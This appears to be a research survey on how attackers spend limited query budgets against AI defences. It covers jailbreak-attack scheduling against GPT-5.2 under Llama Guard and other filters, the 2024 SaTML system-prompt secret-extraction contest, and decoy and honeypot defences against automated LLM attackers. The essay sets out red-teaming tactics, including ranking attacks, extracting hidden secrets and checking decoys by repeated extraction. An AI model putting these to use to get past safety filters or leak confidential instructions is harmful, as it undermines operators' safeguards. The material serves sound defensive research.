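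One scheduler always followed the ranking by past success rate. Another used Thompson sampling, which started from the past rates and updated them after each request. The third used a language model to reorder the attacks for each request after reading descriptions of the attacks and the target. The fourth combined the language model's ranking with live results. The table shows success rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 without added defences. Without past rates, the first scheduler used a fixed random order.

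| Scheduler | First attempt, with past rates | Within five, with past rates | First attempt, without past rates | Within five, without past rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 36% | 77% | 5% | 19% |
| Thompson sampling | 43% | 78% | 40% | 64% |
| Language model | 39% | 79% | 20% | 55% |
| Language model and live results | 44% | 80% | 32% | 61% |

With five attempts, live feedback added little for an attacker who already had past rates. Attackers succeeded 77% of the time with past rates alone, 64% with live feedback alone, and 78% with both. Live feedback was more useful for choosing the first attempt, where it alone did slightly better than past rates alone.

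On two other models, adding Thompson sampling to good past success rates lowered first-attempt success, from 92% to 86% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59% to 50% on Gemma-4-26B. Further exploration wastes attempts when the past ranking is already accurate.

However, collecting past rates takes many attempts. Testing 30 attacks once on each of 50 requests takes 1,500, while the attacker in the main experiment could make at most 500, and the fixed order needed only about 260 on GPT-5.2. An attacker who had to collect the rates themselves would make most of their queries before the attack began. Relying on past rates makes more sense for someone who can reuse them in many campaigns or take them from published research.

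The language model's advice requires no contact with the target, but it uses computing power. On GPT-5.2, ranking the attacks took almost 11,900 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) per request, compared with 3,535 for carrying out the attacks in the fixed order. About 90% of the ranking's input was the same for every request, so the attacker could reuse the processing of that part. Even so, the method mainly suits attackers who have few attempts but plenty of computing power, such as those who can risk only a few flagged queries.

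Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used prior knowledge to allocate queries among several attacks on image classifiers. Their method repeatedly gives more queries to the attack that improves the results most per extra query, much as the basic model weighs the gain from one more probe against its downside. Some attacks got only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 queries because more rarely helped.

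They then tested these fixed allocations on 13 defences they had not used when choosing the allocations. For one type of image change, 4,000 queries matched or beat a standard set of attacks on 12 of the 13, although the standard set used up to 7,566 queries. An allocation learned on some models can therefore work on others without live probing. However, these attacks need access to the model's internals, which attackers of deployed systems seldom have.

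### When past results go out of date

Past results are less reliable once the defender changes something. The October study added three defences to GPT-5.2, one at a time. Backtranslation tries to infer the intent behind a request, SmoothLLM checks whether the model's responses stay consistent when the request changes slightly, and Llama Guard is a separate model that detects harmful content. The past success rates remained the same. The table shows success within five attempts.

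| Defence | Fixed order | Thompson sampling | Language model | Language model and live results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| Backtranslation | 62% | 62% | 67% | 67% |
| SmoothLLM | 51% | 55% | 54% | 55% |
| Llama Guard | 19% | 25% | 28% | 35% |

Llama Guard changed the ranking most. The attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten, and the one that had been seventh became the best. An attacker who followed the old ranking succeeded on 19% of requests, and live feedback raised this to 25%. With Backtranslation, feedback did not change the success rate within five attempts, but it raised the rate on the first attempt from 12% to 25%.

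Thompson sampling probably gained so little against Llama Guard because it had too many attacks to compare. It made about 440 attempts, an average of 15 for each of the 30 attacks, and most attempts failed. The *RedTWIZ* planners had about twice as many probes per strategy before their scored conversations began. Across the targets and defences, success within five attempts also varied by 2 to 8 percentage points between the best and worst of five request orders, so the smaller gains in the table may not be reliable.

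*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* tested attackers without past success rates only on undefended models, so it does not show whether outdated knowledge is worse than none. Thompson sampling gave each past rate the weight of only five observations, so a few failures were enough to lower an attack's ranking. An attacker who trusted the old results more would have taken longer to correct the ranking.

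Attackers in the Nova contest had good reason to distrust old results. The defenders changed after every tournament, often in response to the most successful attacks, and the shuffled labels made it hard to match a defender with its earlier record. An attacker could only find out directly which of its strategies still worked by probing again.

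## A secret-extraction competition and a honeypot test: free probing and decoys

Amazon capped practice at 200 unscored conversations per match-up. An earlier contest, held for the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security, set no such cap but penalized attackers for every scored chat. Its best defenders planted false answers for attackers to find.

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe a capture-the-flag (CTF) security contest they organised, in which attackers tried to make a language model reveal a secret. Defenders hid a random six-character secret in the instructions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Meta's Llama-2 70B, and could protect it with further instructions and up to two output filters. Both models date from 2023, but the weakness has persisted. In November 2026, Serpa, Rocha and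 Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, reported extracting a secret from 296 of 363 models.

### Fifty points per scored chat

In the probing phase, attackers could chat with every defence as often as they liked while it guarded random secrets. In the scored phase, each defence behaved in the same way but guarded one fixed secret. A team that found the secret after n scored chats earned a base score of

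max(0, 1050 − 50n)

Each team also had ten guesses per defence, and ten wrong ones reduced its score for that defence to zero.

A probe was therefore worth 50 points for every scored chat it saved. If each scored chat succeeds independently with probability p, the expected base score is

50 · [ 20 − (1 − p) · (1 − (1 − p)²⁰) / p ]

| Success rate per scored chat | Average chats to first success | Expected base score |
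|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 391 |
| 10% | 10 | 605 |
| 20% | 5 | 802 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 925 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 994 |

Improving an attack adds by far the most points when its success rate is low. Raising the rate from 5% to 6% adds about 53 points, while raising it from 40% to 41% adds about 3. An attacker with a limited number of probes should therefore move on to another defence once the attack on the current one works fairly often.

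The rules also made hard defences more valuable. Each team that broke a defence reduced its value by 15% for every team that broke it, including those that had already done so. A single-chat success was worth 614 points before bonuses if 3 teams broke the defence, but only 103 if 14 did. Probing was therefore most useful on defences that few other teams could break.

### The price of being late

The bonuses gave teams a reason to hurry, but the 15% reduction did not, because it applied to every team equally. Under the original rules, the first team to break a defence earned 200 extra points, as much as it would gain by using four fewer scored chats. The second team earned 100 and the third 50.

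According to the contest's website, LLM CTF, probing opened on 27 January 2024 and scoring began on 4 February. By then, teams had worked out how to break many of the easier defences. In an announcement to the teams, *Slight scoring change, other reminders* (SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF, 2024), the organisers acknowledged that the best strategy was to submit the first correct guess the second scoring opened. This favoured teams in convenient time zones and threatened to overload the server.

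The organisers therefore let the bonus for later teams shrink gradually from 200 points, over 36 hours for GPT-3.5 defences and four days for Llama-2 defences, though the second and third teams still got at least 100 and 50 points. From the fourth team on, each day's delay on a Llama-2 defence lost 50 points, the same as one scored chat, so another day of probing was worthwhile only if it saved more than one scored chat. On a GPT-3.5 defence, nine hours' delay lost as much. After the four days, these teams could keep probing Llama-2 defences until the contest closed on 3 March without losing more points.

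Probing also cost money. Each team received $20 of credit to query the models, and SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *LLM CTF Updates* (2024) announced another $8 after a software fault. The 65 attacking teams averaged about 2,100 chats each, or 50 for each of the 42 defences that counted towards a team's score. Twenty dollars would cover 2,100 chats only if they averaged less than a cent each. The credit was not a strict limit, because teams could use their own accounts with the model providers when the organisers' access failed.

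### 137,063 chats

Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. Of the 137,063 chats, 5,461 (4%) succeeded. This rate makes the defences look stronger than they were, because each attacking team averaged 116 chats against each defence it tried. Teams broke the defence in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of one team with one defence (51%).

The dataset labels each chat as probing or scored, but Debenedetti and colleagues report only combined totals. The scoring rule gives a rough idea of the split, because only the first 20 scored chats against a defence could earn base points. If no team went beyond 20, the 1,186 pairings produced at most 23,720 scored chats, so at least 83% of all chats were probes. The totals don't give a success rate for either phase, so they can't show how much the probing helped.

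In the successful pairings, teams extracted the secret about nine times on average. Some of these repeats were probably practice, since a team would want to know how reliable an attack was before risking points on a scored chat.

The scoring rule also let attackers probe within a scored chat, because a chat of ten messages reduced their score no more than a chat of one. Chats with four or more attacker messages succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with about 3% for single messages. Part of this gap may be because attackers continued the chats that were going well.

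The final ranking offers some evidence that preparation helped. According to SaTML 2024 LLMs CTF's *Thanks to everyone and congrats to the winners!* (2024), the winning team, WreckTheLine, prepared well during the probing phase, broke more than 30 defences on the first day of scoring, and within a week had broken all 42 that it could attack. The third-placed team, Hestia, also broke 42 but used more chats, and finished behind a team that broke 41. WreckTheLine may also have been more skilled, so its lead doesn't measure the effect of probing alone.

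### Why the winning defences used decoys

All three winning defence teams planted false secrets in the model's instructions. An attacker who gets a refusal knows the attempt failed and can try something else, but a false secret looks like a success, so the attacker may stop too early or waste a guess on it. The defender also only has to make the wrong answer more likely than the right one, instead of keeping the model from answering, which is hard.

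Hestia's two defences took the top two places, and attackers broke them only three times in total. Five teams broke the second-placed team's best defence and six broke the third's. About 14 teams broke the average defence, counting successes in both phases. But all three winners also filtered the model's output, and nobody tested their defences without the decoys, so the results don't show how much the decoys contributed.

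The decoys shared the weakness that their false secrets stayed the same, because defenders could not change their defences once probing began. While attacking, WreckTheLine noticed that certain strings kept coming back however it asked, and concluded that they were probably false. Its own defence used five fixed decoys, which could use up at most half of an attacker's ten guesses.

Some filters helped attackers identify the real secret. If a defence reacted differently when the true secret appeared in a reply, a team could test a candidate without using one of its ten guesses. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that developers should consider what a filter reveals as well as what it blocks.

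### How many matching answers are enough?

An attacker who suspects decoys can repeat the extraction in a new chat and see whether the same string comes back. Suppose that a share d of extracted strings are decoys. A repeat returns the same string with probability a if the string is real and b if it is a decoy. After k repeats that all match, the odds that the string is real are

(1 − d)/d · (a/b)^k

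The table shows how many matching repeats the attacker needs to be 95% sure that a secret is real, if a real secret comes back 90% of the time. Any given decoy comes back less often when the defence chooses among several.

| Share of decoys | Decoys come back 30% of the time | Decoys come back 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 8 |
| 80% | 4 | 11 |
| 90% | 5 | 13 |

The number of repeats an attacker needs depends more on how consistent the decoys are than on how common they are. If a decoy comes back 90% of the time, just as the real secret does, no number of repeats can distinguish them, and the attacker needs a different kind of check. In the contest, the secret changed between probing and scoring while the decoys did not, so a string that appeared under two different secrets had to be false.

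Decoys make each probe less valuable even when the attacker can eventually detect them. If half of the strings are false and decoys come back 30% of the time, the attacker needs at least four answers to learn what one answer would reveal without decoys. In the basic model's worked example, this raises the minimum budget at which probing is worthwhile from 14 interactions to at least 57.

An attacker who gains G from using a real secret and loses L from using a false one should act once the probability that the secret is real exceeds L/(G + L). A 95% threshold suits an attacker who would lose 19 times as much from a mistake as they would gain from a success, for instance because a wrong password triggers an alarm. The contest did not deduct points for the first nine wrong guesses, so guessing was usually a better way to check a secret than repeating the extraction.

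### False success for automated attackers

Defenders have since used decoys against attack programs. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that replaces a refusal with harmless text that looks like forbidden content. Many attack programs use each refusal to improve the next attempt and stop when their own judge model classifies a response as successful, so a decoy that the judge model accepts ends the search.

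Zhao and colleagues tested four attack programs on six models. In the best case, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 94% to zero. Against the most persistent program, which holds long conversations, the reduction was sometimes much smaller, such as from 79% to 69% on Llama-3 8B. The attackers used GPT-4.1-mini as their judge, and the defence tested its false answers on its own judge before sending them. If the two judges were similar, the results may overstate how well the defence would work against an attacker with a different judge.

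*HoneyTrap* (2026) describes another deceptive defence for language models and measures how often it misleads attackers and how much of their resources it uses. Both measures are useful here because a decoy can use up some of an attacker's budget even if the attacker eventually recognises it.

False secrets can also fool capable agents. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted decoys in web applications and redirected every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy. The attack program ARTEX reported a false secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. It did so in five of those reports even though it labelled another item as a decoy.

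The redirection reduced real break-ins by Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 tasks to 5. In the basic model, a defender who notices probing shuts down the campaign. Here the attacker can keep using resources after the campaign has effectively ended, because the copy still responds.

### Twenty computers and five dollars

When some targets are decoys, an attacker has to decide which targets to spend its budget on. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, published in September 2026, examined this problem with ordinary computers. An agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini faced 12 real machines and 8 honeypots, which are decoy computers that defenders set up to attract and observe intruders. The agent tried to break into as many real machines as possible with a budget of $1 to $5 for its language model.

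The agent could check each machine twice. The first check, made before any attack, rejected four of the eight honeypots and none of the real machines, which lowered the share of honeypots among the candidates from 40% to 25%. The second check, made after the agent had gained access and had better evidence, identified every honeypot in the test. However, the researchers had configured the network so that real machines would pass and honeypots would fail, and a defender might configure honeypots differently.

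Without the second check, the agent spent an average of $0.50 on each honeypot it entered. With the check, it gave up after $0.042. If checking a real machine also costs $0.042, the check pays whenever

0.50 · h > 0.042

where h is the share of honeypots among the machines the agent enters. The threshold is about 8%, far below the 25% that remained after the first check. If the second check caught only half of the honeypots, the threshold would double to 17%, and the check would still pay.

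A check for honeypots can be far more useful when the attacker knows what to look for. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), another AI attacker identified honeypots correctly in 97% of cases with a list of clues and in 19% without one.

### How the budget changed the result

The study compared the full method with two simpler ones. One chose a random machine for every attempt, and the other divided the budget equally among the machines. The table gives the total number of real machines each method broke into over three runs at each budget.

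| Budget per run | Random choice | Equal division | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| $3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| $4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| $5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

With $1, careful selection made no difference. At the larger budgets, the first success usually cost about $0.90 or more, so $1 barely covered one break-in. With $3 or more, money saved on one machine could pay for progress on another. The advantage should disappear again at much larger budgets, because the agent could break into only four of the 12 real machines. The full method had almost reached that limit at $5, and the other methods would probably catch up with enough money.

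Avoiding honeypots explains little of the lead at $5. The full method spent $0.18 per run on them, compared with $0.20 for random choice and $0.23 for equal division. The few cents saved could not pay for another break-in, which cost more than a dollar on average. The full method also ranked the machines by the severity of their known flaws, and lowered a machine's priority as spending on it grew. At the $5 budget, the researchers tested the method without the first check, without the second check, and without this spending penalty.

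| Version | Break-ins over three runs | Spent before first break-in | Spent on honeypots per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11 | $0.91 | $0.18 |
| No first check | 10 | $0.74 | $0.61 |
| No second check | 8 | $1.28 | $0.31 |
| No penalty for past spending | 1 | not reported | $0 |

The penalty for past spending mattered more than either check. Without it, the agent kept returning to the same unproductive machines and had only one success in three runs. It wasted nothing on honeypots because it never got as far as attacking one. The penalty gave the agent a rule for when to stop, which the airport attacker also needed.

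Without the first check, the agent made one fewer break-in, which could easily be chance, and reached its first real machine sooner. An attacker who wants only one machine might therefore do better to skip the first check and rely on the second. But skipping it also more than tripled the money wasted on honeypots, which gives an attacker who wants several machines more reason to check first.

### Doubt as a defence

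A honeypot that an attacker recognises after four cents does little direct damage to the attack budget. It may still affect whether the attacker continues. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, write the value of continuing an attack as

U = p · q · V − C

where p is the attacker's estimate of the chance of reaching the target, q how genuine and useful they expect it to be (from 0 to 1), V its value to them and C the cost of the operation. The attacker continues as long as U is positive.

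Suppose stolen data is worth $1,000 to an attacker, with p = 0.3, q = 0.9 and C = $150, so U is $120. Eight honeypots that each waste $0.50 raise C by only $4. If the attacker learns that some of the data is false and q drops to 0.5, U falls to zero. In this example, doubt about the result discourages the attack far more than the money lost on decoys.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues point out that defenders may want the opposite effect. To exhaust or study an intruder, a defender has to keep q high so that the attacker keeps devoting resources to a worthless target, but to make the attacker leave, the defender has to lower q. Neither approach is likely to deter someone who values the target almost without limit, although decoys can still delay them. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues measured only the defender's side of this exchange, so it is still unknown how much doubt would make a real attacker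 give up.
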